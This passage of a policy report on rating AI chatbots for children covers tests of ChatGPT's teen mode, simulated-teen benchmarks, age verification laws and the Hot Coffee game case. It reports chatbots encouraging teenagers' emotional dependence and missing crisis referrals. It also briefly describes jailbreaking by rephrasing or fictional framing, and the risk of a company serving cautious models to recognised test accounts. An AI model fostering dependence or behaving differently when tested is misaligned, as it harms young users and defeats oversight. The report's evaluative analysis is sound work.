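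The institute bases the overall rating on the severity and likelihood of each harm, rather than averaging the marks for the eight principles. A severe harm makes a product unacceptable unless the harm is unlikely. ChatGPT could therefore get the worst overall rating even though it got the worst mark on only two principles. It got "high risk" on four and "moderate risk" on the other two.

#### Crisis referrals

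Three psychiatrists first decided that responses to 201 of the institute's 390 mental-health prompts should include a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a named type of professional or a general medical service. Testers then sent the prompts from accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent's account.

| Replies to the 201 prompts that | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
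| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "call 911" | 88% | 78% |

ChatGPT therefore missed more than one in four of the referrals the psychiatrists wanted. The fall from 77% to 74% is about six prompts and could easily be chance, but both figures are far below the institute's threshold. ChatGPT fell below the threshold on three red lines: suicide and self-harm, delusions, and disordered eating.

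The changes also varied by subject. The share of replies that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3% for depression and from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% for substance use. ChatGPT also gave crisis resources for 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit disorder, though none of them warranted it. Before the launch, nearly all replies to the 201 prompts contained a question, often about whether the user was in immediate danger, but afterwards only 13% did.

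OpenAI disputes the trend. Fried (2026) reported in *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says* that the company's own larger-scale data show under-18s saw hotlines more often over the period. Both claims could be true, because more hotlines in conversations about drugs could outweigh fewer in conversations about depression. A rise in the total also would not show whether hotlines reached the teenagers who needed them. Outsiders would need OpenAI's data to find out.

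The institute acknowledges a weakness in its before-and-after design: OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September, so the teen mode may not have caused the differences. The institute also did not measure how often its graders agreed. These limits affect small changes more than large ones, and disagreement over whether a reply named a hotline is unlikely to explain a drop from 63% to 3%.

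#### Parental alerts

OpenAI offers to alert parents when its systems flag a high-risk conversation on a linked account. To find out what triggers an alert, testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent and posed as one of four teenagers: one with suicidal thoughts, one who self-harmed and two with eating disorders. Their conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour and were explicit almost from the start, but no alert arrived.

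In the main tests, which ran for weeks, the Youth AI Safety Institute received four alerts. Two came before the launch, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. The two after the launch came within an hour, but neither gave the time of the conversation. The institute concluded that alerts depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is.

OpenAI replied that the testers had not waited long enough. The link between a parent's and a teenager's account takes about three hours to start working, a delay the company mentioned on its help pages only after seeing the institute's draft. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) quotes OpenAI's view that most of the testing may have finished before the controls were active. According to NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026), the institute's director,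 Tom Siegel, answered that several accounts had passed the waiting period and still produced no alerts.

OpenAI's objection weakens the institute's conclusion about what triggers an alert. The accounts that produced alerts had longer histories than the new ones, but their links had also been active for longer, and either could be the reason. Siegel did not say how many of the new accounts had passed the waiting period. If there were four, a system that caught half of such conversations would still have missed all four about 6% of the time. The late alerts from before the launch are better evidence that the system is unreliable, since OpenAI's target is one hour. A worried parent who linked the accounts that evening would also have had no reason to expect a three-hour gap.

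#### Age prediction

OpenAI uses software to estimate whether an account registered to an adult belongs to a child. To test it, staff at the institute opened several accounts as 19-year-olds and wrote as younger teenagers for seven days. They sent about 1,000 prompts about topics such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but OpenAI never moved the accounts into the teen mode or asked for proof of age.

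The company told Fried that it relies on several signals, not just what a user says, and can take up to two weeks to decide. In the meantime it gives users some extra protection, though less than in the teen mode. A seven-day test was so too short to show that the prediction fails, but it shows that a 13-year-old who registers as an adult can go at least a week without the full protections, while replies that mention the child's age may lead parents to think those protections are on.

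#### Friendly talk, and what worked

Under OpenAI's rules, ChatGPT should not encourage emotional dependence in under-18s or imply that it has feelings. The Youth AI Safety Institute tested this with 168 prompts on accounts for a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old, and found that the launch had changed very little. When a tester wrote that friends thought she talked to the chatbot too much, it replied both before and after the launch, "You don't have to stop talking to me." The finding is persuasive because the institute judged the replies by OpenAI's own standard, and because neither the linking delay nor the age check affects the result.

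Several protections worked. ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual roleplay. It generally did not give methods of self-harm or plans for restrictive diets, and the institute's clinicians thought much of its crisis advice was sound. When testers described danger from another person, it reliably suggested talking to a trusted adult. Replies became about half as long, although their reading level rose from eighth grade to nearly tenth.

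The dispute is partly about what a feature is for. Parents can set Study Hours in ChatGPT, during which new chats start in a tutoring mode that gives hints instead of answers. Testers left this mode by deleting a short tag from their message, and ChatGPT then completed every assignment. The institute counted this as a failure, but OpenAI told Fried that it had designed the feature to be flexible after consulting teenagers and education experts. A rating body could avoid such arguments by publishing its definition of failure before it starts testing.

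#### The institute's funding

The institute takes money from the industry it assesses. Its funders include Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest, according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*. The institute says funders have no control over its results, and its conflict-of-interest policy keeps their employees off its advisory board, as TEACH Magazine reported. The money evidently did not lead to a lenient rating for OpenAI. It could still affect which products the institute tests or which rivals look better by comparison, and we cannot tell from the ratings alone whether it does. The institute rated Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, "moderate risk" in March 2026.

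Common Sense Media has a reason to rate chatbots harshly, because it campaigns for chatbot laws. Film and game rating bodies have a simpler conflict of interest, since they depend on fees from the companies they rate. A tester independent of both the industry and any campaign would be easier to trust, but it would need another source of funding.

### Simulated teenagers and younger children

Human testers are too slow to measure rare failures, so researchers have begun to use one language model to play the child and another to grade the chatbot's replies. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 32,555 such conversations with 18 chatbots. Twelve clinicians helped design the study and wrote 106 scenarios about teenagers aged 13 to 17. Each conversation lasted up to 20 exchanges, and a model graded it on 22 criteria.

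The design allowed controlled comparisons. When a chatbot suggested telling a parent, for example, the software copied the conversation and continued it twice, once with the teenager agreeing and once with the teenager refusing. The two conversations were identical up to that point, so any later difference came from the teenager's answer or from the randomness of the models.

The chatbots failed 43.3% of the applicable criteria, with individual rates ranging from 14.0% to 62.4%. When the researchers added instructions saying that the user was 13 to 17 and telling the chatbot how to protect teenagers, the rate fell to 24.9%, with a range of 7.5% to 43.6%. The instructions worked best against behaviour they explicitly discouraged. Failures on emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, but the chatbots still failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time.

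Several failures became more common when the simulated teenager persisted, which a single-message test would have missed. Without the added instructions, failures on both help with substance misuse and mental-health diagnosis rose by about 12 percentage points when the teenager pushed back against a refusal. When the teenager turned down outside help, failures on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 points without the instructions and by 1.6 points with them.

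The headline rates do not measure the share of teenagers' conversations that go wrong, because the scenarios were difficult by design and Mock and colleagues counted a criterion as failed if the chatbot failed it in any branch of a scenario. Clinicians checked the automated grader on only 30 conversations. Its judgments matched theirs well on whether a criterion applied, but less well on whether a reply met it. No teenagers checked whether the simulated teenagers were realistic. The researchers tested the chatbots through developer interfaces, so the results do not cover features such as parental alerts.

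*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) tested 13 models, most of them openly available, on 500 questions written to resemble those of younger children, aged 7 to 11. Another model scored each answer from 1 to 5 on points such as safety, tone and suitability for the age group. Telling a model that it was answering a child of that age raised the average score by 1.67 points. In 100 simulated conversations of five questions each, the weaker models' answers got worse as the child kept asking. Stating the age raised the scores but did not slow the decline, which came mainly from curt refusals and less emotional support, not from more harmful content.

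Arif and colleagues also examined 65 answers to children whom a parent or relative might be harming. In about a quarter of them, the chatbot sent the child to a parent or family member without ruling out the one who might be responsible. The Youth AI Safety Institute counted advice to tell a trusted adult as an improvement. It usually is, but one of the institute's own test characters lived with an abusive father, so graders have to check which adult the chatbot recommended.

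Other benchmarks give very different failure rates. Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues' *CAREBench* (2026) uses 500 prompts in 12 categories, some of them written from the point of view of an adult who wants to manipulate a child. Failure rates among seven leading models ranged from 2% to 58%. Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety and the Results are Concerning* reported that the average model failed nearly half of KORA's scenarios. These numbers cannot be compared because each team chose its own scenarios and definition of failure. Within a single benchmark, though, the gaps between models are wide enough for a rating to be useful to parents.

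A result in one language may not hold in another. The models Arif and colleagues tested scored significantly lower in Urdu than in English, mainly because the smaller ones did badly. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) tested 13 openly available models on risks to Chinese teenagers, and every model got negative scores on more than half the items about meeting people offline. The IARC questionnaire works across borders because a game contains the same scenes everywhere, but a chatbot would need separate tests in each major language.

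### What a workable examination would need

A rating body should publish its criteria but keep its test conversations secret. KORA is open so that developers can use it to improve their products. KORA describes one company, Pebble, that changed its model provider because of the results, adjusted its instructions to the model and ran the benchmark again. That is a good way to fix an app, but a company that did the same with a rating body's test could raise its score without removing the underlying problem. The institute acknowledges this risk in its published method.

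Outsiders cannot check tests that are kept secret. The rating body could write new scenarios for each round and release some of the old ones, leaving out any that contain dangerous details. It should also open its test accounts anonymously, because a company that recognised them could give them a more cautious model, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleaner when their software detected an emissions test.

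Simulated users can supply enough conversations for testing. Suppose a rating covers six kinds of failure and three age groups, which makes 18 combinations. Supporting a 95% pass rate for each combination takes at least 18 × 59, or 1,062, conversations without a failure, and a 99% pass rate takes at least 5,382. Mock and colleagues ran about 1,800 conversations per chatbot, so the lower standard is clearly practical. The higher one would take about three times as many conversations as they ran.

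The simulated users should talk to the product that children get, with its filters, memory and settings. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Making AI Safety Evaluations Smarter* says this is why the institute's staff run their own accounts, set to a particular age, instead of sending prompts straight to the model. Some accounts should be months old, because neither the institute's new accounts nor its heavily tested ones represented the important case of a teenager who has used ChatGPT only for homework and then mentions suicide for the first time. People would still have to check alerts and parental controls and review a sample of the automated grades.

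Companies would also have to report changes to the product and submit it for retesting. Mock and colleagues' results show that a change in the written instructions alone can matter as much as a new model. AI products often change weekly or monthly, as KVIA reported when the institute opened, so a full examination after every change would be impractical. The rating body could instead run a shorter set of tests each time and repeat the full examination if the results changed. Even the shorter set would need hundreds of conversations, because an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 5% to 10% requires about 430 conversations before the change and as many after it.

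Different users can also have different versions on the same day. During one of the institute's simulated mental-health crises, ChatGPT interrupted to ask which of two replies the teenager preferred, saying the feedback was for "a new version of ChatGPT". A rating would have to cover such trials, or the company would have to keep them off children's accounts.

The rarest failures, such as those in one in 100,000 conversations, would take too many tests to find. They will appear only in real use, where only the company can see them. An auditor would need to see the conversations that the company's filters had flagged and a random sample of those they had passed, because the filters would miss failures they don't recognise. Strangers would then be reading some of children's most private messages. Removing names would help, though a long conversation can identify a child without them. Laws that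 require companies to report serious incidents could provide some of the same information with less intrusion.

A chatbot's rating should also have an expiry date, because a parent who reads an old rating cannot know whether it still applies. PEGI has begun to replace some old game ratings. The Youth AI Safety Institute dates its assessments, but its January 2026 rating of xAI's chatbot Grok was still on its home page after it had added one for Google Search in July.

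A rating might reasonably last six months, although no research supports a particular period, and it should lapse sooner if the company replaces the model without a retest. If a lapsed rating just disappeared, a company with a worse new model might prefer to stay unrated. App stores could instead treat the product as 18+, which would cut the company off from children whose parents use the stores' filters until the product was retested.

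## How shops, cinemas and app stores keep children out

A rating has no effect on a child who can get the product anyway. CARA cannot stop a cinema from selling a 14-year-old a ticket to an R-rated film, and the Comics Code's administrators could not take a comic off a news-stand. Both relied on other businesses to refuse to stock the product or to turn away the customer.

### Businesses that refused unapproved products

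In the 1950s, regional wholesalers delivered American comics to news-stands, drugstores and grocers in bundles of magazines. Many wholesalers and shopkeepers refused comics without the code's seal, because local campaigners were watching the racks and shops could easily fill the space with something else. When EC Comics launched a new line without the seal in 1955, wholesalers returned bundles unopened. EC's publisher, William Gaines, then joined the code, but the comics kept losing money and he closed them within about a year. He kept *Mad*, which the code did not cover because he had turned it into a magazine. Dell's wholesome comics still sold in the millions without the seal.

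Console makers have more control over games, because a console normally runs only software that its manufacturer has approved. According to Better Internet for Kids, a publisher cannot release a game across the main consoles in Europe without a PEGI rating. In the United States, the large shops' trade association, whose members made about three-quarters of sales, required publishers to get a rating for every boxed game. It also committed its members to ask anyone buying a Mature game for photo identification.

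A wholesaler or console maker can decide once to refuse a product and apply that decision everywhere, but refusing customers takes a new decision at every sale. That decision often falls to a teenage cashier with a queue waiting, and each refusal costs the shop money. Cinemas have promised since 1968 to keep unaccompanied children out of R-rated films, though no law requires it.

### The undercover shopping surveys

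The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, tested these promises from 2000 onwards. It recruited 13- to 16-year-olds and sent them alone to try to buy things rated unsuitable for their age. The FTC reports that they visited 899 cinemas and shops in 39 states for the 2003 survey. The results by chain in FTC (2008) add up to 253 attempts to buy a game and 250 to buy a cinema ticket. In the FTC's 2011 survey, the totals were 278 and 264.

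The table gives the share of teenagers who managed to buy each product. The 2006 figures are from GameSpot's *FTC: Game industry self-policing improving*, and the last row is from a 2013 FTC release on fieldwork done from April to June 2012.

| Survey | Mature-rated games | R-rated cinema tickets | R-rated DVDs | Unrated DVDs of R-rated films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 85% | 46% | not tested | not tested |
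| 2001 | 78% | 48% | not tested | not tested |
| 2003 | 69% | 36% | 81% | not tested |
| 2006 | 42% | 39% | 71% | 71% |
| 2008 | 20% | 35% | about half | about half |
| 2009 | 20% | 28% | 54% | 58% |
| 2011 | 13% | 33% | 38% | 47% |
| 2013 | 13% | 24% | 30% | 30% |

With about 260 visits, a result near 30% could be five or six points too high or too low by chance. The rise in ticket sales from 28% to 33% may therefore not reflect a real change, and the FTC did not treat it as significant. The fall for games from 85% to 13% is too large to be due to chance.

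Chains differed widely. In 2008 GameStop sold a Mature game to 6% of its young visitors, while the video-rental chain Hollywood Video sold one to 40%. The cinema chain AMC turned away 95% of its young visitors in the last survey. Results for the smaller chains are only a rough guide because they rest on about 15 visits each.

### Why game shops improved most

Embarrassment was part of the reason game shops improved. The Entertainment Merchants Association's *FTC Survey*, a 2013 article by the trade group for game and DVD shops, says the industry was "unpleasantly surprised" by the first results and then revised its policies and retrained staff. But the FTC also published results for named cinemas and DVD sellers, which improved more slowly.

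Game sales were also concentrated in fewer companies. All of the FTC's game visits in 2011 were to six chains, so a new policy at six head offices could change the whole result. Nearly a quarter of the cinema visits that year were to companies too small for the FTC to list separately. Those cinemas sold tickets to 49% of the teenagers, compared with about 28% at the named chains.

Game shops also faced checks more often. The FTC's *Marketing Violent Entertainment to Children* (2009), a report to Congress, notes that most of the game retailers surveyed belonged to an ESRB-run council that sent undercover shoppers to its members twice a year. A manager who expects another test within months has more reason to keep reminding staff than one tested by the FTC every year or two.

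These explanations leave out motive, and results for the discount chain Target suggest that it mattered a great deal. In the last survey, Target refused all 37 teenagers who tried to buy a Mature game but sold R-rated DVDs to 51% of those who tried. Both ratings use the same age, 17, and staff could presumably ask for identification just as easily in either case. The obvious difference is that states had passed a series of laws on violent games, with no equivalent for DVDs. The Entertainment Merchants Association had fought those laws up to the Supreme Court, and it told its members that "our best argument against government regulation is effective ratings enforcement in stores."

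The argument worked in *Brown*, where Justice Scalia cited the FTC's 2009 report as evidence that the voluntary system already kept many children from buying Mature games. Shops did turn children away, even if they did so to protect the industry. That motive suggests, though, that enforcement could slacken once the threat of legislation has gone. *Brown* removed most of that threat in June 2011, and game shops enforced the ratings just as well in the spring of 2012, but one survey so soon after the ruling can't show whether enforcement will last.

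The 2013 survey appears to have been the FTC's last, so the most recent results describe shops as they were more than fourteen years ago, and most people now download their games.

Even at the time, the surveys covered only one way of getting a restricted product, and they included nobody under 13. They did not count children whose parents or older brothers bought the game for them, or who bought a ticket for a PG film and went into a restricted one. The shops' refusals also had no effect on advertising. GameSpot reported that 16 of the 20 Mature games the FTC examined for its 2006 review had run advertisements on websites where under-17s seemed to make up at least 45% of the audience, the industry's own limit.

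### How products got round the gates

The comics boycott lasted only as long as publishers needed the wholesalers. In 1973 a New York dealer, Phil Seuling, began buying comics directly from publishers for specialist shops. The shops got a larger discount but in exchange could not return unsold copies. Their customers were mostly older readers who came specifically for comics, so the owners had little reason to care about the seal. In 1984 DC published an issue of *Swamp Thing* without it, and the series kept selling. By the end of the decade specialist shops sold most American comics. Publishers could then ignore the code without losing many sales, and the seal lasted until 2011 mainly on titles that would have passed anyway.

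Film studios got around age limits by releasing a film in cinemas with an R rating and then selling a longer, unrated version on DVD. The FTC warned in 2008 that some of these versions contained material that might have earned an NC-17. Shops often had weaker policies for unrated discs than for R-rated ones. In the FTC's survey that year, the electronics chain Best Buy sold R-rated DVDs to 62% of the teenagers and unrated ones to 81%. Nearly six in ten parents did not know that an unrated version could contain extra adult material, according to Digital Trends. Shops closed much of the gap between unrated and R-rated sales once the FTC began to measure it, and by the last survey teenagers were no more likely to get an unrated DVD than an R-rated one.

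Downloads have created a larger gap. Steam, the main online shop for computer games, shows a PEGI rating only if the publisher wants it to, and Apple uses its own ratings. At PEGI's June 2026 meeting, officials said that console companies were losing developers to Steam because it has fewer rules. A store with strict rules can therefore lose business to a laxer one, which puts pressure on it to relax them. PEGI hopes that the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, or the planned Digital Fairness Act will bring Steam into its system. Legislation has already changed Steam's practice in Germany, where it has hidden games without an age rating from customers since November 2024 because German law requires one.

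### How children reach chatbots

A chatbot company can reach children in several ways from the start. The simplest is through a web browser, where no store rating or parental consent applies. Koh (2026), in *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors*, points out that people can use ChatGPT without registering and Gemini, Google's chatbot, without a Google account. The company then doesn't have even a self-reported birth date for these users.

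Children also come across chatbots inside other products. Grok is part of the social network X, and other companies have put chatbots into messaging services. A parent who approved a messaging app two years ago may not know that it now includes a chatbot.

Some developers publish their models as files that anyone can download and run. A model running on a family's computer needs no account, and its developer cannot see the conversations or add a safeguard later. Setting one up takes some skill, so few young children are likely to do it themselves. The greater risk is that a small company uses such a model to build a website offering companion chatbots, which it can do without anyone's permission.

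### Character.AI's age limit and age prediction

Some companies have set age limits on the chatbot itself. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would ban under-18s from open-ended chats. Kathleen Farley of the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, compared the ban to film and game ratings in Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after using the service, called the plan "meaningless" unless the company explained how it would check ages. Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law Project, which campaigns against harmful technology, said that an age limit gave companies no reason to design chatbots differently, although some adults are vulnerable too.

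Farley's comparison is only partly right. A cinema that turns away a 14-year-old is applying CARA's rating of the film. Character.AI set its own age limit and checked ages itself, and nobody sent undercover teenagers to test the checks. There is still little public evidence of whether they worked. More than 2 million of its American accounts belonged to minors when it went bankrupt a year later, so it had identified many of them, but the number of children it missed is unknown.

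Anthropic requires every user of Claude to have an account, looks for signs that a user is under 18 and closes the accounts it identifies, according to Koh. Google and OpenAI allow teenagers but apply extra restrictions to their accounts. To enforce any of these policies, companies have to find children who have lied about their age, and they increasingly rely on software that predicts age from behaviour.

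Software that predicts users' ages misses some children and wrongly flags some adults as children. A service with 20 million users might have 2 million minors, which is close to the proportion among Character.AI's American accounts. If its software recognises 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults, it misses 200,000 children and flags 900,000 adults, who make up a third of everyone flagged. The company can lower the threshold for flagging users to miss fewer children, but it will then flag more adults.

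How readily a company should flag an account as a child's depends on what it does next. If it closes flagged accounts, an adult flagged by mistake has to produce a document or a photograph of their face to get back in. If it only switches them to a teenage mode, a mistake inconveniences an adult much less, so the company can tolerate more of them. But a teenage mode protects children only as well as its safeguards work, and prediction can also be slow. ChatGPT left testers who said they were 13 in its adult mode for at least a week.

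Zhang Renwen of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore proposed, in Koh's article, that companies make youth safety filters the default for everyone. If adults had to prove their age to turn the filters off, a child whom the software missed would still get the safer version, including a child using a browser without an account. Adults who want franker answers but do not want to identify themselves would also be left with the filtered version.

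### Age checks in app stores

App stores could check users' ages so that each chatbot company doesn't have to. The Texas App Store Accountability Act, passed in 2025, requires app stores to verify every user's age and get a parent's consent before anyone under 18 downloads an app or buys something in it. Developers must say whether each app suits under-13s, 13- to 15-year-olds, 16- and 17-year-olds or only adults, as Cobler and Nguyen (2026) reported in *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect*.

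The Texas boy J.F. could install Character.AI because its 12+ rating got it past his parents' filter. Such a law would have required Apple to ask his mother first, whatever the rating. But she would have seen the same misleading 12+ rating in the request, because the law lets stores rely on what developers tell them. Developers are not liable for a wrong rating if they apply a widely used industry standard consistently and in good faith.

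One provision suits chatbots particularly well. It requires a developer to notify the store before a change that "materially changes the functionality or user experience" of an app, and the store must then ask parents again. A company that gave its homework helper a romantic personality would presumably have to notify the store. It is less clear whether replacing the underlying model without changing the menus would count.

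A similar law takes effect in Alabama on 1 January 2027, according to *Key Developments With State App Store Accountability Acts* (2026). Utah's takes effect on 6 May (Deseret News, 2026), and Louisiana has delayed its law until 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparing Enacted App Store Accountability Acts* (2026) notes that Utah and Louisiana also require consent the first time a child opens many of the apps already on a phone. Both states let a developer ask the store to keep minors out of an app, which would give a companion chatbot company that wants only adult customers a simple way to exclude children at download.

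#### The Texas law in court

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (a technology trade group) and a student group sued in October 2025. In December Judge Robert Pitman blocked the law before it could take effect. He compared it to making every bookstore check ages at the door and get a parent's permission before a teenager could come in or buy a book. He applied strict scrutiny, the demanding test that California's game law failed in *Brown*.

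The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, let the law take effect in late May 2026 and gave its reasons on 4 June in *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026). It thought the law probably regulates commerce, since a child who installs an app accepts a contract and often gives up personal data in exchange, even when the app is free. If so, Texas needs only a "reasonable fit" between the law and its purpose. The court also thought Pitman was wrong to call the age-rating rules too vague. Apple then began checking ages in Texas, according to Tech Times' *Apple App Store Use in Texas Begins Mandatory Age Verification* (2026).

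On 6 July Justice Alito refused to block the law again, in two one-sentence orders (ABC News, *Supreme Court won't block state from enforcing age verification law*, 2026). The appeals court heard full arguments on 4 August. Texas's lawyer told the judges that an app store is more like a shopping mall than a bookstore (Sellers, *A court is weighing whether Texas can require age checks*, 2026). No ruling had been reported by early December, so the law is in force but its constitutionality is undecided.

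The June order is weaker evidence than it looks, because it only predicts who will win, and one of the three judges agreed to let the law take effect without joining the reasoning. In the blog post *Fifth Circuit Keeps Doing Fifth Circuit Things*, Goldman, a law professor who opposes all compulsory age checks online, criticises the court for initially lifting the block without explanation. The order does not discuss *Brown*, in which Scalia doubted that a state could stop children from hearing speech without their parents' prior consent. The Texas law requires consent for news and Bible apps as well as for companion chatbots. A law limited to apps with romantic characters would burden less speech, but it would single out apps by their content, which courts usually treat with more suspicion.

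The Fifth Circuit has been more willing to accept age checks than duties to filter content. In July 2026 a panel of the court held that precedent now rules out one challenge to the age check in a separate Texas law on social media. It kept that law's filtering duty blocked because a federal statute protects websites from liability for what their users post. The full court has since agreed to rehear the case, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Will Review Texas Content-Filtering Law Ruling*. A chatbot company would find it harder to rely on the federal statute because its own model writes the replies.

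#### The privacy objection

Matt Schruers, the trade group's president, argues that people shouldn't have to hand over personal data to use the internet, just as they shouldn't have to show identification to enter a bookstore. A shop assistant checks a driving licence and hands it back, but an online check can leave a copy that somebody might steal. The Texas law applies to every user, so adults would run that risk to protect children. Apple also objects to collecting the documents and to being legally responsible for the result.

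The law limits what data stores may collect and requires them to encrypt it. The appeals court added that apps already collect a lot of data about children. That is a reasonable argument for involving parents, but a weak reply to adults who don't want to give Apple a passport. A single check at an app store is still probably safer than separate checks by dozens of chatbot companies, some of which are small and, like Character.AI, at risk of bankruptcy.

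### Operating systems, model suppliers and payment firms

California's Digital Age Assurance Act, which takes effect in January 2027, introduces an age check that needs no documents. A parent who sets up a child's phone or computer will be able to enter the child's age, and the device will then send apps only the user's age group, one of four, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1856 (Wicks)* (2026). Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety* says that large technology companies supported the law, and links this approach to the risk of data theft when each website does its own checks.

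The operating system is the most promising place for an age gate, because it runs both the app and the browser. But it relies on whatever age someone has entered, so a child using a parent's old laptop would count as an adult. As enacted, the law also covered apps more than websites. According to EFF's *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (2026), amendments under discussion in May would make all browsers and websites request the user's age. EFF, a digital-rights group, opposed them as a threat to speech, privacy and security. The objection is serious, because every website would get information about every visitor's age, even if the website has nothing to do with chatbots.

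Model suppliers resemble the comics wholesalers. Many chatbot apps rent their model from one of a few large companies, which could refuse any app that lacked a current rating or adequate protection for children. This check would cover websites as well as apps. But the supplier usually does not know how old the app's users are, and an app maker that loses one supplier can go to another or use a downloadable model. A supplier that also sells its own chatbot would have the awkward power to refuse its competitors.

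Payment firms have shown that they can influence a shop that a rating body could not. In July 2025 Valve, which owns Steam, removed some sexual games after payment companies complained that the games broke the card networks' rules. Payment firms could likewise refuse to process payments for a companion service that did not check ages, even one running on a downloadable model. But developers of the removed games had little chance to appeal, and some complained that the rules were vague. Many children also use free chatbots, which payment firms could affect only by threatening their makers' income from adults.

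## What happens when a company breaks the rules

A shop or app store can only turn away children who are too young if the label is accurate, and most labels now depend on what the company tells the rating body. Companies sometimes leave things out, and the best-documented case is the hidden sex scene in *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*.

### The "Hot Coffee" case

Rockstar Games released *San Andreas* in October 2004, and it became the year's best-selling game in the United States. The ESRB rated it Mature, with descriptors that included "strong sexual content". During development, Rockstar had made an interactive sex scene, which it disabled but left on the discs without telling the ESRB. In June 2005, players released a program called "Hot Coffee" that switched the scene on in the PC version. Console players later reached it with cheat codes and add-on devices.

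On 20 July the ESRB announced that its investigation had found the finished scene on the discs of all three versions, and that the players' program only unlocked it (ESRB, 2005). Rockstar replied that it had never meant anyone to see the scene. The ESRB still revoked the Mature rating, because the scene was relevant to the rating and the program was spreading. Rockstar agreed to tell shops to stop selling the game. Shops could put Adults Only stickers on their copies or exchange them for a version without the scene.

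The new rating hurt the publisher, Take-Two, because shops stopped selling the game. Wal-Mart, which sold nearly a quarter of all games in the country, did not carry Adults Only titles and removed the game at once, The Washington Times (2006) reported. Other large chains did the same. Take-Two put the cost of returned copies at $24.5 million, according to the FTC. By comparison, the ESRB's maximum fine has never been higher than $1 million.

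The ESRB then tightened its rules. It told publishers, in an email obtained by Game Developer, that a disabled scene can still affect a game's rating, so they had to remove such content from the disc or disclose it. The ESRB also asked them to check every game released since September 2004 and report hidden content by 9 January 2006. Games with content reported by the deadline could be re-rated, and publishers that failed to report content could be punished if somebody later unlocked it. In June 2006 the ESRB's president told a House subcommittee that fines would soon go up to $1 million, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *ESRB promises heavy fines for publisher nondisclosure*.

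The FTC, meanwhile, had argued that Take-Two and Rockstar deceived customers by advertising a Mature rating without revealing that the discs held content the ESRB had never rated. The companies settled in June 2006 without a fine. They agreed not to misrepresent ratings and to set up a system for reviewing all of a game's content before submitting it. Each later violation could cost them up to $11,000. Representative Fred Upton complained that the settlement was not even "a slap on the wrist". The FTC's head of consumer protection, Lydia Parnes, replied that the law did not let the agency impose a civil fine for what Rockstar had done.

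The case is good evidence that a private rating body can punish a major publisher if shops support it. But players discovered the hidden scene about eight months after the game's release, so the case gives little reason to think that such a body can find hidden content.

### What the disclosure rule would mean for a chatbot

Chatbots can often write sexual or violent material that their operators try to suppress with further training, written instructions and filters. Users sometimes get past these protections by rephrasing a request or presenting it as fiction, which is known as jailbreaking. As with Rockstar's scene, the product can still produce what the company has blocked, and outsiders can unblock it.

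The ESRB's rule would require the operator to remove the material or disclose it. Removal is rarely practical, because a model has no separate file of sexual scenes to delete. Developers can leave some texts out of the training data, but the model may still produce similar material from what remains. Disclosure is easier, but if ratings had to reflect everything a determined expert could extract, nearly every general-purpose chatbot would be rated 18+, and parents could no longer use the label to compare products.

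A more useful rule would consider how much effort a user needs to get round the restrictions. A player had to install a program to see Rockstar's scene, but a child can try to get round a chatbot's restrictions just by typing. The rating could cover whatever a child's account produces after ordinary persistence, such as asking again or claiming that the request is for a story. The company would also have to tell the rating body about any harder methods it knew of. It would face a penalty for hiding one, but not for being surprised by a new one, provided it reported and fixed the problem quickly.

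Fixing a chatbot is much cheaper than recalling a game, because the operator can change the product on its own servers, perhaps in an afternoon. That is good for children, but it removes most of what made the *San Andreas* case expensive, since the company has no returned boxes to pay for. A rating body would therefore need another way to deter companies from concealing faults.

Downloadable models are more like discs, because their developers lose control of the copies. Users can retrain them to produce material that the developer removed. The ESRB faced a similar problem when players added new content to games, and in its email it said only that it was "exploring" what to do.

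### How the private penalties compare

| Who acts | What it can do | Why companies care | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESRB, for boxed games | Fine publishers, order new labels or a recall, suspend access to ratings | Most shops refuse unrated games | It does not publish its fines |
| ESRB, for downloads | Correct the rating | Store pages and parental controls use it | The developer pays nothing for the earlier error |
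| PEGI | Fine publishers under its code of conduct | Console makers require a rating | Fines can be tiny, and Steam and Apple's iOS store are outside the system |
| CARA | Refuse or withdraw a rating | Most cinemas want rated films | It cannot punish a cinema that admits children |
| App stores | Remove the app | The app loses new customers | The website still works |

The ESRB's power over boxed games is contractual, because publishers accept its rules when they submit a game. Suspension is probably the strongest threat. Slashdot's *ESRB Outlines Publisher Fines*, which passed on a report from the games site 1UP, listed it alongside a $1 million fine. In 2023 the ESRB confirmed that it had fined publishers for incomplete disclosure but would not discuss the cases, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Loot box disclosure fines are a joke*, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has ever imposed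 a large fine or whether it treats big publishers like small ones.

The ESRB describes prompt correction of a downloaded game's rating as "an effective enforcement mechanism". Correction helps parents who check the label afterwards. But a developer that gave false answers has already benefited from a lower rating, and its only penalty is losing that benefit.

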